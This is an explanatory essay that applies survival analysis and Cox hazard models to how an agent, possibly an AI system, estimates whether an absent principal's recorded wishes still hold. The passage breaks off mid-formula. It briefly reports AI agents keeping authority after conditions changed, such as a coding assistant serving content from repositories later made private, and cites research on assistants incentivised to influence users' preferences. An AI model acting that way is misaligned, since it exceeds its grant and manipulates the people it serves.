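# Using Life Events and World Events to Judge Whether an Absent Principal's Wishes Still Hold

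## Acting on instructions that may no longer hold

People often leave someone else in charge of their affairs while they are away, such as a relative, a lawyer, a property manager or, increasingly, an AI system with access to accounts and payments. The person who leaves is the principal, and whoever acts for them is the agent. The agent works from wishes the principal recorded before leaving. Some of those wishes may change during the absence, and if the principal is hard to reach, the agent may not hear about it. But the agent can watch for events in the principal's life or in the world, such as a bereavement, a move or important news, that make a change of wishes more likely or show that one may have happened. After such an event, the agent should trust the record less. Working out how much less, and for which wishes, requires some mathematics from survival analysis, the branch of statistics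 that studies how long things last before they change.

Suppose Ana is away for 24 months. Her agent can reach her only through a slow and costly channel, so it cannot check every decision with her. Before leaving, she asked it to keep her flat, hold her shares in a named company, pay part of her mother's care bill and give regularly to a local charity. Each is a standing instruction, a recorded wish that the agent keeps applying until Ana says otherwise. In month 10, her mother dies. In month 14, Ana accepts a permanent post in another city. The agent learns of both events but receives no new instructions.

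The care payments clearly no longer have a purpose, except perhaps to cover a last invoice. The other instructions are harder to judge. Someone with a permanent job elsewhere may want to sell the flat, let it, or keep it because she grew up there. She may or may not want to keep giving to a charity in a town she has left. Neither event has any obvious bearing on the shares. It would be a mistake either to stop everything in month 10 or to carry on unchanged until month 24.

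For each instruction, the agent needs a confidence, the probability that the recorded wish still holds. The agent's distrust is one minus its confidence. If its confidence in the charity gift is 0.9, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to Ana no longer wanting it.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry stored information from one task to the next, describes a stored preference in almost the same terms, as "a standing instruction the agent applies". It distinguishes this from a plain fact, which is only evidence for the agent to weigh. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record of authorization that the principal creates and can revoke, and counts even a thermostat's setpoint as a minimal one. A thermostat's owner can easily change the setpoint, but revoking an instruction is expensive for Ana, so it can stay in force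 long after she would have withdrawn it.

Deployed systems already fail in a related way. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 44 of them, an agent's authority had stretched beyond its original purpose, which they define as a grant staying available after its original conditions have changed; 28 of the 44 involved agents working largely on their own. For example, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning cached content from code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Another 56 incidents involved behaviour that had drifted from the agent's role or from what the user currently wanted, but that category is broad and includes a chatbot that became abusive within sixteen hours of release. The databases hold only publicly reported cases, so these counts can't show how often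 agents fail. The cases of overextended authority that Wang and colleagues describe also concern access and permissions more than wishes like Ana's.

### Changed wishes, wrong records and passing moods

An instruction can fail to match what Ana wants even if she hasn't changed her mind, because the record may have been wrong from the start. *HabitusMem* (2026), a proposal for storing an AI assistant's memory as beliefs about what the user wants now, gives the example of a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste. Similarly, if Ana's agent had inferred the charity instruction from donations she made to please a colleague, the instruction would have been wrong on the day she left. Because this kind of error doesn't depend on how much time has passed, an agent that puts its chance at 5 percent should start with a confidence of 0.95 instead of 1 and multiply every later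 figure by 0.95. The calculations for Ana assume that the record was right when she left.

Moods can lead an agent to make the opposite mistake, treating a wish as changed when it has not. Suppose a friend tells the agent in month 5 that Ana was grumbling about the charity's fundraising letters. She may be over it in a week. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes in its review of how preferences change that hunger and arousal reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risk. Temporary states like these are not a good reason to rewrite a standing instruction.

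*Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps a remark like "only sixty tonight" with that evening's task. It saves a usual limit of forty dollars only if it judges, past a threshold of 0.8, that the speaker is stating a lasting fact or asking it to remember one. After that, only an explicit correction can replace the saved record. This rule keeps moods out of the record, but it would also leave Ana's care payments running after the funeral, because nobody has issued a correction.

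*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) examined whether changes of mind last, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that the same people had answered three times, about two years apart. For each question, it tested whether changed answers tend to persist to the next interview or people tend to return to their earlier positions. Return was the better account in 71 percent of 536 datasets and lasting change in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. The method cannot show how many individuals changed permanently, and a survey answer costs no money, unlike a monthly donation. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to a growing body of work on longer-running panels that does find attitudes changing after major life transitions. The two results are compatible. For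 Ana's agent, a grumble is weak evidence of a changed wish on an ordinary day but deserves more weight a month after her mother's death.

A person's behaviour alone may not show whether their wishes still hold. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in real usage data. In 77 percent of them people kept coming back to the same category, and in 13 percent the interest faded. Sudden bursts were harder to interpret, because a burst may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest.

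Even a real and lasting change doesn't settle which wish should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. They compared eight ways of deciding whether the assistant should serve the earlier or the later Alice's preferences, and found that each either encourages the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or is far too cautious. Ana's case is easier because she left no instruction to ignore her later self, and both events altered her circumstances. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, distinguishes preferences changed by circumstances from giving in to temptation, and suggests that the new preferences are the better standard when they result from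 something like illness or parenthood. Ana's agent can reasonably aim for what she wants now.

### Hazard and the survival formula

Political scientists use survival analysis to study how long a cabinet stays in office or how long a voter takes to settle on a candidate. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey (2010), in *Event History Methods*, set out the functions involved, and they carry over directly to a recorded wish. Let T be the time at which the wish changes, in months since Ana left. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that T is at least t, in other words that the wish has lasted until then. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which a wish that has not yet changed changes now, per unit of time:

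h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of T, which describes how the possible times of change are distributed. Dividing by S(t) limits the calculation to wishes that still hold at time t.

Now let the hazard be a constant, h. Survival probability then falls, at every moment, at a rate equal to h times its current value: dS/dt = −hS. A wish that certainly held at the start has S(0) = 1, and the solution is

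S(t) = exp(−ht)

With no other information, this is the agent's confidence that the wish still holds. The charity gift example assumes a hazard of 0.01 a month, which is illustrative, not measured. At that rate, about one in 100 such wishes still standing at the start of a month changes by the end of it. Confidence is exp(−0.10) = 0.905 at month 10 and exp(−0.16) = 0.852 at month 16, and would fall to one half after about 69 months.

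| Month | What has happened | Confidence in the charity gift | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana leaves | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | Her mother dies | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 14 | She accepts a post in another city | 0.869 | 0.131 |
| 16 | Nothing new | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 24 | The absence ends | 0.787 | 0.213 |

In this model, the agent's confidence that the wish still holds declines smoothly, but the wish itself changes all at once, at a moment the agent does not know. Real preferences can also drift. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, a study of Netflix film ratings, Koren (2009) noted that people's taste in films and music shifts gradually, while a change in the family can drastically alter their shopping. Ana slowly losing interest in the charity would be drift, and deciding in month 14 to give in her new city instead would be a sudden change.

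### What a clock leaves out

At month 10 the formula gives 0.905 whether Ana's mother died that morning or is in perfect health, because elapsed time is the only input that varies. If her mother has died, applying the same hazard to the care payments gives the absurd result that the agent would be about 90 percent confident that Ana wants to keep paying for her mother's care.

Some recent AI memory systems use fast clocks of this kind. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for a long-running AI agent, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets a separate rate for each kind of information, with a half-life of 19 days for facts about identity, six days for preferences and five for obligations. With a 30-day half-life, confidence in Ana's charity gift would fall to about a thousandth of its original level by month 10, whatever had happened to her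 mother. Rates like these are no use for an absence of two years, though they may suit an assistant that talks to its user every day.

A slower decay rate would give more plausible numbers, but there is evidence against relying on age at all. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, simulated a collection of facts in which some were close to permanent and others went out of date in about three weeks, then tested how well a search for current facts ranked them. The ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.274 when the search ignored age and 0.015 when it applied one decay rate to every fact. Fitting the rate to each kind of fact, and then to its setting and subject, brought the score back to 0.260, still slightly worse than ignoring age. Koren had found much the same with more than 100 million film ratings. His predictions improved as he discounted old ratings less, and were best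 with no discount. Neither test directly measures the probability that a given wish still holds, but both suggest that age is a poor substitute for evidence of change.

A constant hazard is a simplification. Karhade found that facts in Wikipedia's revision history and in simulated patient records were less likely to be replaced the longer they had lasted, except for chemotherapy drugs. If wishes behave the same way, Ana would be more likely to still support a charity she had supported for twenty years than one she picked the week before she left. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning from changing preferences, rejects steady, endless drift as unrealistic and assumes instead that people change quickly when their circumstances shift and then settle.

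Undecided voters are a closer parallel to Ana's case. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey warn against assuming that the rate at which these voters make up their minds climbs steadily towards election day, because it may well rise and fall with the party conventions and debates. Ana's agent needs a hazard rate that also changes with events, and the simplest way to get one is to multiply the ordinary rate by a number, the hazard ratio, after each relevant event.

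The agent also has to recognise which events are relevant, since this is seldom stated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user doesn't mention cycling the second time, but the injury rules out the old commute for now. Similarly, a death notice for Ana's mother doesn't mention the care bill or the charity. Which of Ana's wishes the death affects, and how much, depends partly on whether she held each one for its own sake or because she believed it served some other aim.

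### Where the parts of an answer come from

Such an agent needs to draw on several fields. Survival analysis supplies the formula and a way for events to change the hazard. Psychologists and sociologists have measured how much people's attitudes and preferences change after life events. Doctors and lawyers have long worked with treatment directives and wills, which record the wishes of people who can no longer speak for themselves. Researchers on AI memory test whether a system detects that its stored information is out of date.

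Nobody appears to have combined these pieces into one model, fitted to data, for an absent principal. Karhade fits a survival model to stored facts, but its inputs are how often a fact comes up and how much its value changes between observations, with no input for an event such as a bereavement. *Uncovering life-course patterns with causal discovery and survival analysis* (2020) does cover life events. It uses Cox models, a standard method in which a person's characteristics multiply a hazard, to study how long people go between events such as a wedding, a divorce and the purchase of a car. But it predicts behaviour, and a wish can change without any visible act. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests memory systems on 15 months of simulated app activity, in which users' habits and preferences change on different timelines in response to seasons and life events.

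*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this case. Its simulated users keep the same preferences until a life event changes some of them, and the chance of such a change is based on a 13-week study of 160 people. But that chance is the same for every life event, and the users keep talking to the assistant throughout the six months. Ana's agent would have to treat a bereavement differently from a new job, and might go most of a year without hearing from her.

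## A model in which events multiply the rate of change

For a bereavement and a new job to count differently, each needs its own effect on the hazard. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, set out what became the standard way to do this. He wrote the hazard as a baseline multiplied by a factor that depends on measured inputs, and he allowed those inputs to change over time. For one wish and one kind of event, the model is

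h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b · x(t))

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, which applies when no relevant event has happened. The time-varying covariate x(t) is 0 until the event happens, 1 while its effect lasts, and 0 again afterward. The period when x(t) is 1 is called the effect window. The hazard is exp(b) times the baseline during this window, so exp(b) is the hazard ratio, and it equals the baseline at other times because exp(0) = 1. A ratio of 3 corresponds to b = 1.10. A ratio of 1 means the event doesn't affect how likely the wish is to change, and a ratio below 1 means the event makes a change less likely.

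The constant-hazard formula for confidence no longer applies, because the hazard now moves. With h(t) in place of the constant h, the solution becomes

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the accumulated hazard, the integral of h from 0 to t. If the hazard is constant over separate stretches of time, no calculus is needed. The agent multiplies each monthly rate by the number of months it lasted and adds up the results.

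The outcome in the model can be something other than a death or a machine failure. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI agents. Time is measured in search steps, the outcome is a correct prediction, and the event is leaked test material.

### The charity gift after a bereavement

In the charity gift example, the illustrative baseline hazard is 0.01 a month. If a parent's death triples the hazard for six months and Ana's mother dies in month 10, the accumulated hazard by month 16 is 10 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.03 = 0.28. Confidence is then exp(−0.28) = 0.756, compared with 0.852 if her mother had lived. The table leaves out the move in month 14, and its last two columns repeat the calculation with a baseline of 0.001 a month.

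| Month | Baseline 0.01, no event | Baseline 0.01, bereavement | Baseline 0.001, no event | Baseline 0.001, bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 12 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.988 | 0.984 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| 16 | 0.852 | 0.756 | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| 24 | 0.787 | 0.698 | 0.976 | 0.965 |

The hazard returns to normal in month 16, but confidence does not recover, because a wish that changed in month 12 remains changed. An event with hazard ratio r and an effect window of w months multiplies all later confidence by exp(−h0 × (r − 1) × w). Here that is exp(−0.12), or 0.887.

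Tripling the hazard raises the agent's distrust at month 16 from 0.148 to 0.244. Distrust less than triples because some of it had already built up before the death, and the higher rate applies for only six months.

With the lower baseline, the same bereavement lowers confidence from 0.984 to 0.972, a difference that would rarely alter a decision. The hazard ratio would have to be 45 to lower confidence in such a stable wish to 0.756 by month 16. So an agent that reads that bereavement "triples the risk" of a change of mind learns little unless it also knows how often people ordinarily change their minds about that kind of thing.

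### Events that may already reflect a change

The survival formula holds for external inputs but can fail badly for internal ones, a distinction made in Fisher and Lin (1999), *Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Proportional-Hazards Regression Model*. An external input, such as air pollution in a study of asthma attacks, is not directly related to the process under study. An internal input, such as blood pressure, comes from the person under study. A patient with a blood pressure reading is alive at that moment, so their probability of having survived until then is 1, however much hazard they have accumulated.

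The death of Ana's mother is external, since it would have happened whether or not Ana still cared about the charity. The new job is harder to classify, because Ana chose it. If she took it partly because she had already lost interest in her town, news of the job is evidence of a change before month 14. The formula raises the hazard only from month 14 onwards, so it would leave the agent too confident. If her interest in the charity played no part in her decision, the formula works for the job too.

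Fisher and Lin also point out that time-varying inputs usually make prediction impossible, because nobody knows their future values. Ana's agent can work out its confidence today from the events it has seen, but to forecast its confidence for month 24, it has to assume what will happen to her in the meantime.

### Estimating a hazard ratio

To measure a real ratio, researchers would have to record many people's wishes, check them repeatedly and note each bereavement or move. They would then compare each person whose wish changed with everyone whose wish still stood just before the change.

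Suppose that 100 people in such a study still hold their original wish in month 12, and that ten of them lost a parent in the past six months. One person's wish now changes. If bereavement makes no difference, there is a 10 percent chance that this person is one of the ten. If it triples the hazard, the ten bereaved people count as thirty, and the chance is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25 percent. For any person i, the chance is

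exp(b · x_i) / (sum of exp(b · x_j) over everyone still at risk)

Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare this to a lottery in which people at higher risk hold more tickets. Multiplying the fractions for all the observed changes gives the partial likelihood, and the estimate of b is the value that makes it largest.

The baseline hazard multiplies the top and the bottom of every fraction, so it cancels, and researchers can estimate the hazard ratio without knowing how the baseline behaves. Cox had to add a separate step to estimate the baseline itself. But Ana's agent needs the baseline to calculate a confidence, so it can't do so from a study that publishes only hazard ratios.

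When the study ends, many people's wishes will not have changed. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the researchers know only that any change would come after their last contact with the person. The analysis includes these people in every comparison up to that contact and in none after it. Discarding them entirely would leave only the people whose wishes changed, making wishes look much less durable than they are.

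Cox illustrated the method with 42 leukaemia patients in remission, 21 of them on a drug. Of those 21, 12 had not relapsed when last observed. He estimated that the hazard of relapse was 5.2 times as high without the drug, with 95 percent confidence limits of roughly 2.2 and 13.5. Since the estimate was this uncertain for such a large effect, a precise estimate of a ratio near 3, for an event that only some participants experience, would require a far larger study.

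Censoring also requires an assumption that Cox called "rather strong", which is that we learn nothing about the person from the last contact except that the change had not happened by then. This could easily be false for wishes. Donors who lose interest in a charity may also stop answering its questionnaires, so researchers would lose contact with people just as their wishes changed, and would underestimate the baseline rate.

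### Mistakes in dating events

Therneau and colleagues recommend splitting each person's history into rows, one for each period in which the inputs stay the same. Ana would have three rows, covering months 0 to 10 without a recent bereavement, months 10 to 16 with one, and months 16 to 24 without one. Each row may include only what was known at the start of its period.

They show that breaking this rule can produce a large false effect. Using data on patients with advanced lung cancer, they marked a random 5 percent as "responding" to treatment at each monthly visit. These made-up responses could not have affected survival. Yet when they compared patients who were ever marked as responding with the rest, they got a hazard ratio of 1.9 (p < 0.001). Patients who died early had made fewer visits, so they had fewer chances to be marked.

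A study of wishes could make the same mistake by sorting donors into those who were bereaved at some point and those who were not, then following each donor until their wish changed. The longer a wish lasted, the more time the donor had to lose a parent, so bereavement would appear to make wishes last longer even if it had no effect.

An analysis can go wrong even when its dates are correct. Fisher and Lin describe an analysis of heart patients in which current smokers appeared to live slightly longer, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of those who died had been smokers, but many had quit by the last check before their death, several of them after going to hospital with heart trouble. When the researchers used each patient's smoking status from one check earlier, smoking was clearly harmful. Research on house moves could go wrong in the same way if people tend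 to leave a town once their attachment to it has faded.

A related problem arises when one event leads to another. Fisher and Lin imagine a useless treatment that patients receive only after a complication that doubles their risk of death. A model that includes the treatment but not the complication gives the treatment a hazard ratio of 2. This may do no harm if the agent only has to predict, because the treatment is a good sign of the complication. But if Ana's agent multiplied a ratio for a parent's death by one for clearing out the parent's house, each estimated without the other, it would count the death twice.

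### Repeated surveys

Attitude surveys often interview the same people only every year or two. If someone's answer differs between two interviews, the change could have come at any point between them. Many people will change between the same two rounds of interviews, and the researchers cannot tell who changed first. The partial likelihood depends on the order of the changes, so it becomes unreliable with so many ties.

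The remedy is to treat time as a series of intervals. Each person gets one row per interval, which records whether the wish changed during it, until it changes or the study loses touch. Let p be the probability that a wish standing at the start of an interval changes by the end, and p0 the same probability without the event. The version in Cox is

p / (1 − p) = exp(b · x) × p0 / (1 − p0)

This is logistic regression, which most statistical software can fit. The quantity exp(b) is now an odds ratio instead of a hazard ratio.

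If changes are rare, the interval model and the Cox model give almost the same ratio. Newsom (2021), in *Survival Analysis*, fitted both models to 7,860 marriages from a long-running Wisconsin study, with time divided into eleven four-year periods. There were 1,034 divorces, and the other marriages were censored. Fewer than 4 percent of the remaining marriages ended in any one period. For people with a college degree, the interval model gave a ratio of 0.597 and the Cox model gave 0.600.

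When changes are more frequent, the agent has to convert odds ratios to hazard ratios. At a baseline hazard of 0.01 a month, 11.3 percent of wishes change in a year. If the hazard is three times as high for the whole year, 30.2 percent change. In an annual survey, that hazard ratio of 3 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.4. Newsom notes that a variant of the regression that uses a complementary log-log link gives hazard ratios directly.

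Long intervals can also hide a short effect. If bereavement triples the hazard for only the first six months of a survey year, the average ratio for that year is 2. An agent that applied that ratio for six months would understate the added hazard by half.

### The shape of the baseline

So far the charity gift example has had a constant baseline. Cox's method does not specify the baseline's shape, but an agent has to choose one to express its confidence as a number. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey warn that different choices can lead to markedly different results, and that social scientists seldom have enough theory to justify any particular shape.

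One common choice is the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to fall, stay level or rise:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

h(t) = (κ/τ) × (t/τ)^(κ − 1)

The scale τ sets how long wishes tend to last, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes as a wish ages. The hazard is constant when κ = 1 and rises with age when κ is above 1. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls with age, so older wishes are less likely to change soon.

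The shape matters most for long-held wishes. Suppose κ is 0.5 and τ is about 417 months, chosen so that a wish Ana formed on the day she left has the same confidence at month 24 as before, 0.787. If she had already held the wish for twenty years when she left, the confidence at month 24 is S(264) / S(240), or 0.964. Under a constant hazard, it would be 0.787 for both wishes. To use this difference, the agent must know when Ana formed the wish as well as when she recorded it.

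Karhade fitted Weibull distributions to the lifetimes of recorded facts. A fact's lifetime ended when a new value differed from the old one by more than a set threshold, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two values. Facts that had not been replaced counted as censored. One dataset held 11,157 facts from 107 Wikipedia articles, with 50 revisions sampled per article, and later revisions had replaced 68 percent of the facts. The other held 399,956 facts about 1,163 simulated patients.

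Karhade sorted the facts into groups that behaved alike and found κ between 0.17 and 0.35 in all six Wikipedia groups for which he reports a fit. In the patient records, κ was between 0.26 and 0.64 in nine of the ten groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, a group of only 64 facts, where κ was 1.48. The higher value makes sense because courses of chemotherapy come to a planned end.

There are good reasons not to use these shapes for Ana. Wikipedia's facts change when any of its many editors revises a page, which is unlike one person changing her mind. A program called Synthea generated the patient records, so the lifetimes partly reflect the rules its designers wrote, and Karhade calls for tests on real records. His model also doesn't take life events as inputs, so it can't predict whether a twenty-year-old wish is more likely than a new one to survive a bereavement.

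A log-normal distribution fit better than the Weibull form in every Wikipedia group with a fit and in seven of the ten patient groups. The log-normal hazard rises to a peak before it falls. Karhade argues that the falling phase covers most of the observed lifetimes, so the conclusion that older facts are safer still holds. The early rise could matter for an agent, though, because it would make the first weeks or months after a wish is recorded riskier than the first days.

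### Differences between people

The hazard in a group can fall even if no one's wishes become firmer with age, because some people are more changeable than others. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the individuals at highest risk tend to leave a group first, so the pattern for the group can differ from the pattern for its members. AcaWiki's *Heterogeneity's ruses*, a summary of their paper, mentions released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending may fall over time only because the most persistent offenders are soon back in prison.

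Statisticians call this hidden difference frailty. The course notes *Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2017) give a common formula in which person i's hazard is θ_i × h0(t), where θ_i is a personal factor that nobody observes.

If half of all donors have a constant hazard of 0.002 a month and the other half 0.018, the average is 0.010 at first. Among donors whose wishes still stand, it falls to 0.0085 after two years, 0.0064 after five, and 0.0040 after ten. By then most of the higher-hazard donors have changed their wishes and left the calculation, which lowers the average even though each donor's own hazard stays the same.

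Karhade's simulations probably contain an example of this. He generated facts about people's current state, such as their treatment or employment, with a true shape of 1.2, so that each fact became more likely to change as it aged. He estimated shapes between 1.15 and 1.24 when he analyzed aggressive disease, routine care and stable chronic illness separately, but pooling the three gave 0.90, which made the hazard appear to fall. Facts lasted about seven times as long in stable illness as in aggressive disease, and mixing such different lifetimes is enough to reverse the apparent trend.

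If Ana's agent knows nothing about how changeable she is, it can use the group's falling hazard without adjustment, because that hazard correctly describes a randomly chosen donor. Frailty becomes a problem if the agent knows, for example, that Ana revises her plans every few months. A standing instruction of hers that has lasted two years is then less reassuring than the group's curve suggests, unless she has seen it during that time and left it unchanged.

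At the other extreme, some people may never change a particular wish. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey describe split-population models, which treat part of the population as having practically no risk of the event. If 30 percent of donors were in that group, confidence in the gift would never fall below 0.30, however long Ana stayed away.

### Whether the ratio stays the same

The Cox model with a fixed b assumes proportional hazards, so a bereavement multiplies the hazard by the same number whether the wish is a month old or ten years old. The effect window separately accounts for how the effect fades with time since the bereavement.

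Cox tested the assumption on the leukaemia data by adding a term that let the ratio grow or shrink steadily with time. The estimate was close to zero, with 95 percent limits of −0.12 and 0.14 a week. He saw no sign of a steady trend, but the limits are wide enough to include a ratio that quadruples in ten weeks. Fisher and Lin describe another test, which estimates the ratio a second time with more weight on early changes. If the effect weakens over time, the second estimate tends to be larger.

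The assumption of a constant ratio clearly fails in the data on 137 lung cancer patients that Therneau and colleagues analyse. At the start of a trial, doctors scored how well each patient could function. Early on, a patient with a score of 40 had about 5.7 times the hazard of death of one with a score of 75. By 200 days the difference had almost gone. A single ratio fitted to the whole period is about 3.3, which is too low at the beginning and too high later.

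Therneau and colleagues offer two explanations. The score may have gone out of date, since the disease moves fast, or the weakest patients may already have died. Patients with scores of 40 or less made up 28 percent of the group at the start but only 4 percent of those left at 200 days.

Frailty alone can produce the second pattern. If an event permanently triples the hazard for both kinds of donor, then after two years the hazard among donors whose wishes still stand is only 2.07 times as high for affected donors as for unaffected ones. The ratio falls because the event causes the changeable donors to change their wishes sooner, leaving fewer of them in the affected group. Researchers could easily mistake this for a fading effect.

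When proportionality fails, researchers can estimate a separate ratio for each period. Therneau and colleagues do this with the cancer patients, but warn that choosing the periods by looking at the same data will bias a test for differences between them.

An additive model is another option. The event adds a fixed amount to the hazard instead of multiplying it:

h(t) = h0(t) + a · x(t)

For the charity gift, adding 0.02 a month for six months has the same effect as tripling a baseline of 0.01, and confidence at month 16 is again 0.756. But with the baseline of 0.001, the additive model gives 0.873, compared with 0.972 in the multiplicative model. So the two models differ most for wishes that are normally most stable. The additive model is closer to the truth if a bereavement makes people rethink everything, including things they would otherwise have left alone for decades, and the multiplicative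 model is closer if it mainly speeds up changes that were already likely. To tell which applies, an agent would need to see the effect of the same event on wishes with different baselines, since a single published ratio is not enough.

In an accelerated-time model, the event makes the clock run faster. Cox writes the survival probability under a constant level of stress as S0(g·t), where S0 is the normal survival curve and g is the speed of the clock. If bereavement triples the speed for six months, Ana's wish ages 18 months in that time. At month 16 it has aged as much as an undisturbed wish would have by month 28. With a constant baseline of 0.01, confidence is again exp(−0.28) = 0.756.

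The two models give different results when the baseline hazard falls as wishes age. Using the Weibull curve with κ = 0.5 for a new wish, tripling the hazard from month 10 gives a 0.757 probability that the wish still holds at month 16, while tripling the speed of the clock gives 0.772. The second figure is higher because acceleration also moves the wish sooner to ages at which the hazard is lower. Cox showed that the two models cannot be told apart from Weibull lifetimes if each person lives under the same conditions throughout.

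He also suggested what kind of process might lie behind each model. Accelerated time would suit a process in which small shocks accumulate until they exceed some limit, for instance if Ana's irritation with the charity's letters builds until she cancels. Proportional hazards would suit one in which a single large shock causes the change and smaller ones have no lasting effect. Cox regarded his own model as "entirely empirical" and thought it difficult to infer the mechanism from the timing alone. For an agent, the multiplicative model is a reasonable default, largely because it is the one for which researchers publish ratios.

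### Confidence scores in AI memory

Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTree*, describe an AI memory system that adjusts its confidence for new evidence as well as for elapsed time. It stores what a user has said and done, builds more general claims about the user from that evidence, and keeps a confidence for each. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

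L_new = L_base + (L_old − L_base) × exp(−λ × Δt) + w

Here Δt is the time since the last update, λ is a decay rate and w is the weight of the new evidence. Without new evidence, the log-odds drift towards a baseline, L_base. The decay rate depends on the type of memory, and can be zero for content that should last. Suppose the baseline is even odds and the system is 90 percent confident that Ana supports the charity. After one half-life, its confidence falls to 75 percent. Contradictory evidence with a weight of −1 would then lower it to 52 percent.

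An evidence weight changes confidence once, when the evidence arrives, while a hazard ratio changes how fast confidence falls from then on. On the day after her mother's funeral, Ana has probably not yet reconsidered the charity, and confidence in the hazard model has hardly changed. It falls over the following months. To imitate this, PersonaTree would have to raise its decay rate, λ, for a while after a bereavement, but it sets λ by the type of memory, not by what has happened to the user.

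The weighting rule would also tend to miss the event. Before new evidence can affect an existing claim, a validator classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, conflicting with it or unrelated to it. The validator would probably classify a death notice that never mentions the charity as unrelated, and the notice would get a weight near zero.

The two approaches also differ when confidence is already low. If strong contrary evidence lowers PersonaTree's confidence in the gift to 20 percent, then with the same baseline of even odds, it rises to 33 percent after one half-life, even without new evidence. That would be reasonable for a wish that comes and goes, like a taste for a particular kind of food. In the survival model, a wish that has changed does not change back, so confidence cannot rise without new evidence.

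PersonaTree came first in 12 of 18 comparisons with other memory systems, across six benchmarks and three language models. Those benchmarks measure how well an assistant answers questions and follows preferences. They do not measure whether claims held with 75 percent confidence are true 75 percent of the time, and Ana's agent would need to know that before relying on the number.

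## Changes before, at and after an event

In the model so far, an event begins to affect a wish on the day it happens, and a wish that has changed never changes back. Neither assumption always holds. Someone who files for divorce may have changed their wishes a year earlier, and someone who would refuse resuscitation two weeks after leaving hospital may want it again a few months later. The agent's formula has to account for when the change tends to happen and whether it lasts. The calculations again use an illustrative baseline hazard of 0.01 a month.

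### Changes that come before the event

Ben, another absent principal, told his agent to keep paying into a savings account he shares with his wife. After ten months without news, the agent's distrust of this instruction is 0.095. The agent then learns that Ben has filed for divorce. Ben had probably lost interest in saving with his wife before he filed, so the filing is more likely a sign of that change than its cause.

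For a sign, the agent needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Let q be the agent's distrust just before the news. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the event is when the wish has changed as when it has not. The new distrust is

q_new = L × q / (L × q + 1 − q)

If a filing is four times as likely once the wish has changed, the probability that Ben's wish has changed is 0.381 / (0.381 + 0.905), or about 0.30. Counting people gives the same result. Out of 100,000 people in Ben's position, about 9,500 no longer want to save jointly and 90,500 still do. If four in every 1,000 of those who have changed their minds file for divorce that month, and one in every 1,000 of the others, there will be 38 filings from the first group and about 90 from the second, so about 30 percent of the filings will come from people whose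 wish has changed.

The filing lowers confidence all at once, on the day of the news. If it has no further effect on the wish, confidence then declines at the ordinary rate, from 0.704 in month 10 to 0.663 in month 16.

The news also gives the agent some reason to review payments it made months earlier. Before the filing, the agent put the chance that Ben's wish had changed by month 5 at 0.049. After the filing, it puts that chance at 0.152, assuming that L is 4 regardless of when the change happened.

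A sign has little effect if the agent had little doubt to begin with. With a baseline of 0.001 a month, distrust at month 10 is 0.010, and the filing raises it only to 0.039.

Researchers who estimate a hazard ratio in the usual way would miss this effect, because their comparison excludes anyone whose wish changed before filing. The estimated ratio could be 1 even though the filing has tripled the agent's distrust. To measure L, they would have to compare how often people file when their wish has changed and when it has not.

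### Changes on the day itself

The death of Ana's mother ends the purpose of the care payments at once. If an event changes a wish immediately with probability p, then

new confidence = (1 − p) × old confidence

For the care payments, p is close to 1. For the charity gift, it would be much lower. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Ana decides on the day to switch the gift to the hospice that looked after her mother. Confidence in the original gift drops from 0.905 to 0.724, then declines at the ordinary rate to 0.682 by month 16. A 20 percent chance of an immediate change lowers confidence as much as 22 months at the baseline hazard.

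Unlike a sign, an immediate effect doesn't depend on earlier doubt. With the baseline of 0.001, the same 20 percent chance raises distrust from 0.010 to 0.208, while the divorce filing raises it only to 0.039. So if a wish is normally very stable, the agent's answer depends heavily on whether it treats the event as a sign or a cause of change.

### A hazard that rises and fades

People may also reconsider over the weeks and months that follow. The six-month effect window handles this crudely, because the hazard is three times the baseline on the last day of the window and back to normal the next morning. An exponential fade is smoother:

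h(t) = h0 × [1 + (r − 1) × exp(−(t − s) / d)]

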